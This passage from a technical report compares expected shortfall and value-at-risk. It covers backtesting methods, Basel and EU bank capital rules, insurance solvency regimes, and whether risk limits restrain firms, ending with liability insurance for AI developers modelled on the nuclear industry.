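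The rank test finds where each day's result fell in that day's forecast distribution. If the model is right, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The test re-estimates ES from the ranks and compares the estimate with what a correct model would give. The bank must store a whole distribution for every day, whereas the joint test requires only two numbers a day.

Acerbi and Székely simulated 250-day years of losses from Student t distributions, whose degrees of freedom equal the tail index. They compared their tests of expected shortfall at 97.5% with a count of value-at-risk exceedances at 99%. The table gives the share of faulty models that each test detected at a false-alarm rate of just over 4%.

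| Fault in the model | Size test | Joint test | Rank test | VaR count at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses are 22% larger than forecast (tail index 5) | – | 52% | 25% | 37% |
| Tail index is 3, not 10, with the same variance | – | 9% | 31% | 7% |
| Tail index is 3, not 10, with the same 97.5% VaR | 73% | 29% | 63% | 25% |

These results refute the claim that ES can't be backtested, but part of the ES tests' advantage over VaR tests comes from the lower confidence level. In the first row, counting exceedances at 97.5% would detect about 55% of the faulty models with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so measuring the size of the losses adds little. In the last row, the 97.5% VaR is correct, so counting exceedances at that level would reject faulty models no more often than good ones, and the size test is clearly useful. No test does well in every row. The joint test is the simplest to run, but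 it almost never detects a tail that is too thin if the variance is right.

Emmer and colleagues suggest an even simpler approach, which approximates ES by the average of VaR at four levels and backtests each VaR. With four evenly spaced levels from 99% to 99.75%, the average for a Pareto loss with α equal to 2 is 13.9, while the true ES is 20. The method can detect errors in the nearer part of the tail, but it does not test the outermost quarter.

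### Scoring ES together with VaR

Gneiting was not satisfied with absolute tests. He told Risk magazine in 2014 that without an easy way to compare a bank's internal model with a simplistic one, nobody could know that the internal model was better. He helped work out a good answer to this objection.

Acerbi and Székely had noticed that a scoring rule can work for ES if the forecaster reports VaR as well. For a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast e, their rule is

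$$S = (1-p)\left(\frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{Wv^2}{2} - ev\right) + \mathbf{1}\{L > v\}\left(e(v-L) + \frac{W(L^2-v^2)}{2}\right),$$

where W is a constant large enough that W times VaR exceeds ES. For a Pareto loss with α equal to 3, anything above 1.5 will do, but with α equal to 1.1 W has to be above 11. Since no single W works for every distribution, they did not claim a full proof. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel supplied one in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), which shows that the pair of VaR and ES is elicitable under mild conditions.

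The coin-toss example shows why adding VaR helps. At the 50% level, loss A has a VaR of 1 and loss B has a VaR of 0. The correct forecasts of (VaR, ES) are then (1, 1) for A and (0, 1) for B, so no single forecast is best for both and the contradiction disappears. If two losses have the same VaR and the same ES, any mixture of them has those values too.

In *Expected shortfall is jointly elicitable with value-at-risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting use joint elicitability to build comparative backtests, which score a bank's forecasts against those of another model on the same days. Any bank that can calculate ES already has VaR, so reporting both requires no extra calculation. The supervisor must still choose a scoring rule, and the ranking of two imperfect models can depend on that choice. A poor model can also win the comparison if the benchmark is worse.

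### Betting against a bank's forecasts

The tests of Acerbi and Székely apply to a fixed number of days. A supervisor who runs one every evening and acts on the first failure will raise far more false alarms than 5%. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, designed a method that allows daily checks and doesn't assume any model of the losses. Each day they calculate

$$e_t = \frac{\max(L_t - \text{VaR}_t,\,0)}{(1-p)(\text{ES}_t - \text{VaR}_t)}.$$

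The denominator is the average excess over VaR that the bank's forecasts imply, counting days when losses stay within VaR as zero. If VaR is right and ES is not too low, the expected value of this ratio, e, is at most 1. The supervisor starts with an imaginary $1 and each day bets a fraction λ of the current total on the ratio, which multiplies the total by 1 − λ + λe. If the bank's forecasts meet those conditions, the expected total never grows, and by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The supervisor can therefore reject the model on any day the total reaches $20.

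Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $10m and an ES of $12m at 97.5%, and the supervisor starts with $1 and stakes 1% of its money each day. A day without an exceedance multiplies the money by 0.99. A loss of $15m gives a ratio of 5/0.05 = 100 and multiplies the money by 1.99. If the only exceedances are $15m losses once every 40 days, the true ES is $15m. The money then grows by about 34% every 40 days and passes $20 after roughly 400 trading days. If the exceedances are equally frequent but average $12m, as forecast, the money shrinks by about 6% every 40 days.

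The ratio depends on VaR, and the coin-toss example shows that this dependence can't be avoided entirely. Suppose a betting ratio used only the loss and an ES forecast of 1. Its expected value would have to be at most 1 under both loss A and loss B, since the forecast is correct for each. It would then also be at most 1 under the coin toss, where the supervisor should win on average because ES is 1.25 and the forecast is too low.

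Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, consider banks that report only ES. They show that inserting an estimate of VaR doesn't work, because any error in the estimate raises the expected ratio above 1 even if the ES forecast is exactly right. Instead, they run the bet for every plausible value of VaR and count only the lowest total. This requires an assumption about how VaR changes over time. Their version for real markets uses a standard model in which volatility depends on recent losses.

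### How much data it takes

A 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba, cited in John Hull and Alan White's critique of ES in Risk magazine, compared the estimation error of VaR and ES at the same confidence level and with the same number of observations. It found that the two estimates were about equally accurate when losses were normally distributed, but that VaR estimates were more accurate when losses were fat-tailed.

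Standard large-sample formulas give an idea of the size of the difference. For Pareto losses with α above 2, and a confidence level close to 100%, ES needs about

$$\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{\alpha-2}$$

times as many observations as VaR for the same percentage error. The next table gives exact versions of this ratio. Its last column compares ES at 97.5% with VaR at 99%, the switch that banking regulators made.

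| Losses | Both at 99% | ES at 97.5%, VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Pareto, α = 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Pareto, α = 2.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Pareto, α = 2.2 | 12.1 | 4.8 |

With 1,000 observations and a tail index α of 3, the standard error at 99% is about 10% of the true value for VaR and 21% for ES. For typical market returns, estimating ES at 97.5% instead removes most of this difference. When α is 2 or less, the losses have infinite variance and the ratio of the ES standard error to the VaR standard error is not finite.

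Backtests need even more data than these ratios suggest. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated how long the betting method takes to detect understated risk. They recommend rejecting a model when the money reaches $3.50 instead of $20. In their simulations of 1,000 days, the money reached $3.50 less than 4% of the time when the forecasts were correct. The table gives the number of days needed for an 80% chance of rejection when VaR and ES are both too low by the same percentage. The fat-tailed losses have a tail index of 5.

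| Forecasts too low by | Normal, 95% | Normal, 99% | Fat-tailed, 95% | Fat-tailed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| 30% | 92 | 147 | 175 | 465 |
| 20% | 197 | 384 | 491 | 1,371 |
| 10% | 974 | 1,708 | 2,446 | over 6,000 |

At the 99% level with fat tails, 250 days are enough to detect forecasts that are 40% too low but not 30%, and 1,000 days are enough for 30% but not 20%. Detecting a 10% error takes more than 6,000 days, or about 24 years. At the 99.9% level, in a simulation with the same tail index and losses measured from the 95% cut-off, the method takes about 1,900 days to detect forecasts that are half what they should be.

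A lower confidence level can make errors harder to find. If a bank fits a normal distribution with the right variance to these fat-tailed losses, the test needs about 1,200 days to detect the error at 99% and about 3,100 at 95%. The normal model understates ES by 23% at 99% but only 8% at 95%, and the smaller error outweighs the larger number of exceedances.

Errors in timing are also hard to detect. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a bank that reports the same forecast every day while the true risk rises and falls. With fat-tailed shocks, it took about 5,400 days of data to have an 80% chance of rejecting the forecast at the 95% level, and more than 6,000 days at the 99% level. When the shocks were skewed as well as fat-tailed, 6,000 days were not enough at either level. In related simulations, where the bank's model misjudged how volatility changes, a betting rule that used only the last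 50 days did better. Historical simulation makes the same kind of error because it reacts slowly when markets turn.

### The objections that remain

ES can be backtested, despite the claim that it cannot. No scoring rule exists for ES alone, but this matters little when a bank also reports VaR. Two other problems are more serious.

The ES used to set capital often can't be tested against outcomes. Hull and White point out that banking rules base capital on a period of severe stress, and a supervisor has no second period of the same kind to check the forecast against. They make the same objection to VaR calculated for a stress period. The rules also combine different time horizons for different assets, and Acerbi warned that he knew of no backtest that could handle this for either VaR or ES.

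Some losses may be too rare to appear in a bank's record. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that no number of observations guarantees that a test will detect an understated ES for every loss distribution, however large the understatement. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $10m and an ES of $12m at 99%, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing $10bn. That loss alone adds about $100m to its true ES. The chance that 1,000 days pass without it is about 90%, and over those days the bank's losses look the same as they would if the forecast were right. The betting method fails here, and so would any other test that uses only the bank's own losses.

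In this example, the bank's VaR forecast would be almost exactly right and would correctly pass a backtest. VaR is easier to verify than ES partly because it leaves out the loss that would ruin the bank.

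## What bank and insurance regulators chose

Banking regulators use both measures. The current international standard uses ES to set how much capital a bank needs for its trading and VaR to backtest the bank's model. The Basel Committee adopted this standard 23 years after its first VaR rule, and many of its members have yet to put it into force.

### From VaR to ES

In 1996 the Committee began to let banks calculate capital for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, with their own internal models. The rules, as published by the BIS, required a daily VaR at 99% for a ten-day horizon, estimated from at least a year of data. The capital requirement was

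$$\max\left(\text{VaR}_{\text{yesterday}},\; 3 \times \text{average VaR over the last 60 business days}\right).$$

Regulators required the multiplier because capital equal to VaR alone would have given banks little protection. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* points out that a bank with capital equal to its ten-day VaR at 99% should expect to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of 100, or about once every four years. A factor of three also has a rough mathematical justification. For any symmetric distribution with finite variance, VaR at 99% is at most 7.07 standard deviations above the mean, about three times the 2.326 for a normal distribution. A poor backtest could raise the multiplier to four.

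These rules failed badly in 2007 and 2008, when banks entered the crisis with VaR estimates from calm years. In July 2009 the Committee added a second figure, stressed VaR, as part of Basel 2.5. Stressed VaR has the same horizon and confidence level as ordinary VaR but uses data from a 12-month period of severe stress. The bank multiplies each figure by its own multiplier of at least three and adds the results. With both multipliers at three, the requirement for a bank with an ordinary VaR of $10m and a stressed VaR of $20m rose from $30m to $90m.

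The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012) describes the 2009 increase as substantial, particularly for securitisations (bonds backed by pools of loans). But the Committee thought the package had left flaws in the design of the rules, and started a wider review. The first proposals, in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), included replacing VaR with ES. The main reason was that VaR doesn't capture tail risk, whereas ES accounts for both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the cut-off. The Committee expected practical difficulties, including with backtesting, but judged that the benefits outweighed them.

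In its second consultation paper, in 2013, the Basel Committee proposed calculating ES at a confidence level of 97.5%, which gives roughly the same figure as VaR at 99% when losses are normally distributed. The Committee also expected the lower level to make results more stable and less sensitive to extreme outliers. Reducing that sensitivity partly conflicts with the reason for choosing ES, which was to account for extreme losses, but the compromise is sensible because a bank has so few observations beyond 99%.

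The Committee adopted ES in January 2016. It then found technical problems with that version of the standard and issued a revised one in January 2019. Bankers call the whole reform the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). A bank's trading book is the set of positions it holds for trading.

### The calculation step by step

The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) sets out the current method. A bank first estimates ES at 97.5% over ten days, then lengthens the horizon for positions it could not sell or hedge that quickly in a crisis. Each risk factor has a liquidity horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. The horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 20 for the share prices of small companies, 60 for the credit spreads of high-yield corporate bonds (the extra interest they pay over safe bonds), and 120 for the volatility of credit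 spreads.

Write h₁ to h₅ for the five horizons, and ESⱼ for the ten-day ES when only the factors with a horizon of hⱼ or longer can move. Then

$$\text{ES} = \sqrt{\text{ES}_1^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{5} \text{ES}_j^2\,\frac{h_j - h_{j-1}}{10}}.$$

Suppose ES is $10m when all the risk factors move, $6m when only those with horizons of 20 days or more move, $4m for 40 days or more, and zero for longer horizons. The formula then gives the square root of 100 + 36 + 32, or about $13m. If every factor had a 40-day horizon, it would give $20m, in line with the usual rule that risk grows with the square root of time.

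The next step is calibration to stress. The bank looks for the 12-month period since 2007 in which its present portfolio would have had the highest ES. Many risk factors have no data going back that far, so the bank may use a reduced set, provided that this set accounts for at least 75% of today's ES. It then scales the result up:

$$\text{ES}_{\text{stress}} = \text{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}} \times \max\left(\frac{\text{ES}_{\text{full, today}}}{\text{ES}_{\text{reduced, today}}},\,1\right).$$

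If the reduced set gives $10.4m today and $30m in the stress period, the stressed ES is $30m × 13/10.4 = $37.5m.

The bank also calculates this figure separately for interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities, then averages the sum of the five with the joint figure. If the sum is $52.5m and the joint figure is $37.5m, the average is $45m. The Committee chose a measure that always recognizes diversification but disallowed half of the benefit between these classes, because correlations seen in ordinary times may not hold in a crisis.

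Some risk factors have too few prices to model. To enter the ES calculation, a factor needs at least 100 real prices in the past year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. The rules call factors that fail this test "non-modellable". For each one, the bank calculates a separate loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the ES calibration. It then combines these losses with only limited credit for diversification. Two such factors with losses of $5m each typically add $8.2m to the capital requirement.

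Finally, the bank's requirement is the larger of its latest total and a 60-day average in which the ES part is multiplied by 1.5. If the figures have been steady, the requirement is 1.5 × $45m + $8.2m, or about $76m.

The Committee kept VaR, at 99.9% over one year, for the additional charge that covers defaults. This is hard to reconcile with its reasons for dropping VaR elsewhere. Defaults produce the lumpy losses for which VaR can penalize diversification, as in the example with two bonds, and no realistic backtest could check a 99.9% annual figure.

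The backtest for the rest of the model still counts exceedances of one-day VaR. For the bank as a whole, a result in the yellow zone raises the multiplier above 1.5, and one in the red zone raises it to 2. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceedances at 99% in a year or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both limits are nearly five times the number expected from a correct model. Each desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which checks whether the daily results from its risk model stay close to those from the bank's pricing models. None of these tests compares the size of the losses beyond VaR with the ES forecast, so a bank could pass them all with a forecast that is far too low.

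### What the reform did to capital

Replacing VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% made little difference by itself. For power-law losses with a tail index between 3 and 5, the range typical of market returns, it raises measured risk by between 4% and 11%. The other changes to the formula have much larger effects. If the bank with an ordinary VaR of $10m and a stressed VaR of $20m has normal losses that all come from the shares of large companies, the ES formula requires about $30m. This is a third of the $90m required under Basel 2.5, because the new formula drops the ordinary figure and halves the multiplier. For a portfolio exposed only to high-yield spreads, the 60-day horizon raises the requirement to $73m. The requirement exceeds $90m only at the 120-day horizon, where it reaches $104m.

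Total requirements nevertheless went up. The Basel Committee (2016) estimated that its first version of the standard would raise market-risk capital by about 22% at the median bank and by 40% on a weighted average. It later estimated a weighted average increase of about 22% for the 2019 revision. Much of the increase must come from charges outside ES, such as those for non-modellable risk factors and defaults, and from a stricter standardised approach, which applies fixed risk weights where a bank or desk has no approved model. Banks must now use this approach for securitisations too.

 

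The blog Digital Finance Analytics, citing the rating agency Fitch, reports that the median requirement fell by 3% among 44 banks using internal models. Fitch thought the banks facing increases might hold more illiquid credit positions or more positions without observable prices.

### Which countries apply it

The Committee's members first planned to apply the standard from January 2019, then from 2022, then from 2023. Canada and Japan had applied it by mid-2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The United States had not, and its regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 with a 90-day consultation. The proposal departs from the Basel text and has no clear starting date.

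The EU postponed its own start date twice, to January 2026 and then to January 2027, so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. These postponements used up the Commission's legal power to delay. Its measures of 4 June 2026, which some reports call another delay, keep the start date of 1 January 2027 but temporarily adjust the rules to give banks relief until the end of 2029.

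The most important adjustment is an optional multiplier for any bank whose requirement would rise. The bank divides its requirement under Basel 2.5 by its requirement under the new rules, and multiplies the new requirement by the result. If the old requirement is €80m and the new one €100m, the multiplier is 0.8 and the bank needs €80m. It recalculates the ratio every three months. For a bank that used internal models under Basel 2.5, VaR and stressed VaR will therefore still largely determine its capital requirement, although the bank must also do the new calculation.

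The Commission also made internal models easier to use. Desks that fail the profit and loss attribution test may keep their models, and a risk factor can enter the ES calculation with as few as two verifiable prices a year. In exchange, factors with few prices get longer horizons. A factor with five prices, for example, gets at least 60 days. Admitting these factors means that more of the ES figure will depend on very little data.

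The European Parliament and the Council were still examining the measures in early August 2026 (Mondaq, *Daily FSR Update*, 2026). Permanent changes may follow. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission was likely to drop a rebate for the standardised approach, while dealers wanted a new parameter to recognize diversification across asset classes.

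In the UK, most of the new rules apply from 1 January 2027 and those for internal models a year later. Firms can keep their existing models during 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In *PS1/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, cited uncertainty about other countries' timing and concerns about competitiveness and growth as reasons for delay. The PRA has since proposed some relief of its own. According to Pithia and Lagan's *FRTB regulation*, less liquid factors would need 16 prices a year instead of 24, and for three years a desk could fail the attribution test without losing its model.

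India has chosen the simplified standardised approach, under which banks calculate neither VaR nor ES. The Committee designed it for banks with small trading books. It multiplies the fixed charges of the older Basel rules by 1.2 for currencies, 1.3 for interest rates, 1.9 for commodities and 3.5 for shares.

### How few banks will calculate ES

Even where the full standard applies, a bank can avoid estimating ES by using the main standardised approach. The bank measures how sensitive its positions are to each risk factor, then applies weights and correlations set by regulators, much as in the RiskMetrics formula. Regulators calibrated the weights to ES in a stress period.

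Most large banks seem to prefer not to use internal models under the new rules. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, and the consultancy EY interviewed executives at 26 global banks, 24 of which used internal models under Basel 2.5. At least ten banks planned to apply for permission to use them under the new rules, according to the Risk.net article *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*. Banks keeping models expected them to cover only 15% to 40% of the trading book, down from an average of 85%, according to ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024). No worldwide count is available, but in 2026 the European Commission still described adoption as very limited. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use models.

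The reasons mostly concern the rules for using models and have little to do with ES as a statistic. Of the 26 banks, 18 named the treatment of non-modellable factors as a key obstacle and 13 named the attribution test. Banks complained that two firms with identical positions could face different requirements because one had bought better price data, and that a well-hedged desk could fail the attribution test over a difference as small as holiday calendars. Some also expected no benefit because of the output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure. ISDA represents banks that want lighter rules, so its account of the burden should be treated with some caution, but the banks' decisions to give up their models suggest the burden is real.

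Some of the banks also said they would keep using Basel 2.5 VaR for day-to-day risk management because it is easier to interpret. After the reform, many banks may therefore calculate capital with a standardised formula but manage risk with VaR.

### Insurers: the median or the mean of the worst 1%

Insurance regulators in Europe chose different measures. Solvency II, the EU regime in force since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its VaR at 99.5% over one year. The Swiss Solvency Test, which became fully binding in 2011, uses ES at 99% over one year.

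VaR at 99.5% is the median shortfall at 99%, so the EU uses the median loss in the worst 1% of years, while Switzerland uses the mean. The table shows how much higher the Swiss figure is for the same losses.

| Losses | ES at 99% divided by VaR at 99.5% |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | 1.03 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.19 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.41 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.89 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Pareto, α = 1 or less | infinite |

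The choice of measure hardly matters for an insurer with many small, independent policies, but for one that covers catastrophes it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. For the three-outcome loss described at the beginning, the EU measure gives $10m and the Swiss measure gives $505m. If the $1bn loss were slightly more likely, the EU measure would be the stricter one.

If the tail is fat enough, the Swiss rule works only when losses are capped. An insurer that models aircraft claims with a tail index of 1, a default value in the Swiss documents, has an infinite ES unless it applies a cap, such as the payout limits in its policies. The EU rule needs no cap, but it also gives the insurer no reason to examine losses larger than the one-in-200-year loss.

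Ease of backtesting can't explain why the EU kept VaR for insurers. Over 20 years, a correct model would produce an average of 0.1 exceedances of annual VaR at 99.5%, so supervisors have almost nothing to count. Neither side seems to regard the other's measure as unacceptable, and in 2015 the EU recognized the Swiss regime as equivalent to Solvency II. The two regimes also value assets and liabilities differently, so we could learn little about VaR and ES by comparing how often their insurers fail. But the Swiss experience shows that a regulator can run a solvency regime on ES, even for companies whose tail losses nobody can check against a long record.

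## Whether a limit on tail loss restrains a firm that bears only part of it

Regulators limit VaR and ES partly in the hope that firms will take less risk. Whether firms do depends on how a manager can comply with the limit and on how much of a large loss the manager or the firm would bear.

### Insuring only the moderate losses

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro study a risk-averse manager who must keep VaR below a fixed amount. They assume a complete market, in which the manager can buy or sell any pattern of gains and losses at a known price. The limit applies once, to the portfolio's value at the end of the period.

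Suppose the manager runs a $100m fund for one year and, without a limit, would borrow to hold shares worth 1.6 times the fund. A regulator requires that the probability of losing more than $10m be at most 1%. The manager buys protection that holds the loss at exactly $10m in moderately bad outcomes, but buys none for the worst 1%, because insurance against a crash costs the most relative to its probability and the limit restricts only how often the loss exceeds $10m, not by how much. The fund pays for this protection, so in every outcome the protection doesn't cover, including the worst ones, the fund ends up with about 11% less than it would have had without the limit.

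Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead, by capping the market price of insuring all losses beyond $10m. The table applies their formulas to this fund, using the parameter values from their illustrations and a cap of $1m.

| | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than $10m | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| VaR at 99% | $55m | $10m | $26m |
| ES at 99% | $60m | $65m | $35m |

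The VaR limit cuts VaR by more than four-fifths but raises the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The expected-loss limit lowers both. It is similar to a limit on ES, but it counts losses beyond a fixed amount instead of those in a fixed share of outcomes, and weights them by market prices.

The perverse effect of the VaR limit depends on the assumptions. A 2008 study by Cuoco and co-authors found that a VaR limit reduces risk-taking if the firm recalculates it continuously, which is closer to what banks do. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the effect is also milder when prices can jump, because the manager then moves towards insuring every outcome. For regulators, the most important assumption is that the manager bears the whole loss. Basak and Shapiro say their model leaves out harm to others.

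### Traders who don't bear the worst losses

A trader who bankrupts a bank loses their job and reputation but doesn't have to repay the bank. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, represent such people with an S-shaped utility function, under which each further dollar of loss reduces utility by less than the one before. They prove that, in many standard models of a complete market, an ES limit does not lower the highest expected utility such a trader can reach. A VaR limit is weaker than an ES limit at the same level, so it doesn't lower it either.

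The trade behind this result earns a small gain almost always and suffers a vast loss very rarely. Suppose a trader can collect $2m for selling $1bn of insurance against an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the event happens, the trader loses $998m after counting the premium. The event fills only a thousandth of the worst 1% of outcomes, and the trader keeps the premium in the rest, so

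$$\text{ES}_{0.99} = 0.001 \times \$998\text{m} - 0.999 \times \$2\text{m} = -\$1\text{m}.$$

Selling more of this insurance lowers ES further. A trader who sells 1,000 times as much has an ES of −$1bn and a possible loss of almost $1tn, and no limit on 99% ES prevents this. ES did expose the trader who hid losses beyond the VaR cut-off, but the premium then was only about twice the expected payout, and here it is 200 times.

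Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call a position like this a ρ-arbitrage. It costs nothing to enter, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a profit. They prove that a limit based on a coherent risk measure fails to restrain a trader who ignores losses entirely if and only if the market offers a ρ-arbitrage. The proof relies on positive homogeneity and on the trader's ability to deal in unlimited amounts at a fixed price. In a complete market, a ρ-arbitrage for ES at 99% exists only if insurance against some outcomes costs at least 100 times the expected payout.

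In the market of the $100m fund, such outcomes are only theoretical. The premium reaches 100 times the expected payout only in outcomes nearly 12 standard deviations into the tail, whose probability is less than 1 in 10³¹. In a market of normally distributed assets without options, a ρ-arbitrage would require the expected return to exceed the safe interest rate by at least 2.665 times the volatility. The expected return on the shares in the fund exceeds it by 0.4 times their volatility.

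Options on real markets are a more serious concern. Armstrong and Brigo tested options on the S&P 500 share index and found that expected shortfall (ES) limits can fail even at very high confidence levels under some plausible fat-tailed models. Whether the limits failed depended heavily on which model the risk manager chose. Even where a model shows them failing, a trader who tried to sell $1tn of insurance would drive the price down and run out of buyers who believed the bank could pay. The result is a good reason not to rely on ES alone to control an options desk, but it doesn't show that ES limits have no effect on real traders.

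Armstrong and Brigo recommend limiting a measure of risk that grows faster than the position. For example, a bank could cap the expected squared loss. With losses measured in millions of dollars, this is about 10 for one of the $1bn contracts and about 1,000 for ten, so a cap of 1,000 would stop the trader at ten contracts.

The bank could also enforce its ES limit throughout the day, as *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) suggests. At each moment, the risk manager calculates ES over a short window, assuming the trader's holdings stay the same. If shares have a daily volatility of 1%, a $10m limit on one-day ES at 99% allows the trader to hold about $375m of them. The limit restrains even a trader with an S-shaped utility function, as long as the trader deals only in the shares themselves. A trader with access to options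 can satisfy the limit at every moment and still take an enormous risk by repeatedly replacing one short-dated contract with another.

### Whose loss the limit covers

A firm can be in the same position as the trader. Suppose a firm has $50bn of equity, and an event with a probability of 0.5% over the next year would cause $1tn of harm to other people. The firm is legally liable for all of it, but can pay only $50bn. If nothing else can go wrong, the event fills half of the worst 1% of outcomes, so

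$$\text{ES}_{0.99}^{\text{society}} = 0.5 \times \$1{,}000\text{bn} = \$500\text{bn}, \qquad \text{ES}_{0.99}^{\text{firm}} = 0.5 \times \$50\text{bn} = \$25\text{bn}.$$

VaR at 99% is zero for both. If the harm doubled to $2tn, society's ES would double and the firm's would stay the same.

Suppose a safety measure costing $1bn a year would halve the probability of the event. It would reduce the expected harm by $2.5bn a year, but the firm's expected loss by only $125m. A firm that cared only about this year's profits wouldn't buy it. It also wouldn't pay anything for a measure that reduced the harm from $1tn to $100bn, since either amount would bankrupt it.

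A limit on the firm's own ES can even make matters worse. If a regulator set the limit at $20bn, the firm could comply by paying $10bn to its shareholders. Its equity would fall to $40bn and its ES to $20bn, while society's ES would remain $500bn and the victims would have $10bn less to claim.

### Developers that could not pay

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate the people it harms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI developers would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay and that many start-ups could not, but he is unsure about OpenAI. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

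These judgements are based on company finances from 2025, and Trout warns that the start-ups' fortunes could change quickly. OpenAI was valued at $300bn in March of that year, but it did not hold that sum in cash, and investors might well sell after a disaster.

Trout had expected the main problem to be firms' inability to pay. He now thinks other pressures matter more, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and competitors' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. He also points out that the standard theory ignores a firm's future profits, which give its owners a reason to avoid bankruptcy. This argument is persuasive for a $20bn loss but much weaker for a $1tn loss, which few if any developers could pay.

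Compulsory insurance would turn part of an uncertain future loss into a yearly bill. If the firm in the example had to buy $20bn of cover on top of its equity, a fair premium would be $100m a year. The safety measure would cut that by $50m, provided the insurer could see that it worked. Its owners already save $125m from the measure, so the total gain would be $175m, against a cost of $1bn. Insurance on this scale would give victims more money, but the premium saving alone wouldn't change the firm's decision.

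An insurer can also inspect its clients, fund safety research and refuse cover to a careless firm. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. But insurance can also make a client less careful, because the client no longer pays the whole loss. Competing insurers may charge too little to win business, or help clients escape liability instead of preventing accidents. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price the risk of each AI company, given their record with cyber insurance. Trout accepts that this is difficult, but replies that a government agency would have the same trouble.

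His preferred rule would apply only to a few leading developers and only to specified catastrophes, and would require cover of perhaps $2bn or more. A developer could not use an insurer that it owns and that insures nobody else, because such an insurer would have little reason to disagree with its parent. After talking to insurers, he expects them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the amount insured, and very little above $500m. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government would have to make insurers pool their funds.

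A legal cap on liability would make insurance easier to obtain. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that bankruptcy already caps what a firm pays, so a higher legal cap backed by compulsory insurance would be an improvement. He suggests that raising the cap far above $200bn would make developers do less business without making them more careful. He offers no measurements to support this, and the example gives a reason to doubt it. With a cap of $200bn and full insurance, the safety measure would save the firm $500m a year, which is still only half of what the measure costs. If the possible harm is large enough, society may also need developers to do less business.

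The state could cover the losses that private insurers won't. Suppose it insured the remaining $930bn in the example and charged a fair premium of $4.65bn a year. The firm would then buy the safety measure, because it would save $2.3bn in state premiums and about $2.5bn in total, which equals the benefit to society. Free state cover would not have this effect, because the firm would save nothing by reducing the state's risk.

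A fair premium is difficult to set because the state must know the probability of a disaster. The premium would be $0.93bn if the probability is 0.1% and $9.3bn if it is 1%, and developers would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure. If a disaster left nobody to compensate, the premium could work only as a tax on dangerous activity.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for AI is the American nuclear industry. A plant's operator is strictly liable, so victims need not prove fault. Victims can also sue the operator's suppliers, though Trout describes the liability as exclusive to the operator. The operator's insurance covers those claims too. The law limits the total liability and requires insurance. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover and sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Because it has no competitors for this cover, it can share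 safety advice without helping a rival.

The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

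This is good evidence that insurers and an industry body can influence safety, but INPO's warning mattered partly because the Commission could shut the plant. The United States has no comparable body that licenses AI models, so an AI insurer would have less leverage. It is also hard to tell how much of the nuclear safety record is due to insurance and how much to the regulator.

AI developers differ from nuclear operators in other ways. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspection remains useful for years, but a developer may replace its leading model within months, and many businesses run copies of that model at once. Utilities mostly served separate territories and lost little by sharing safety knowledge, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of users on the same day, which makes the risk harder to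 pool.

### What a limit needs beside it

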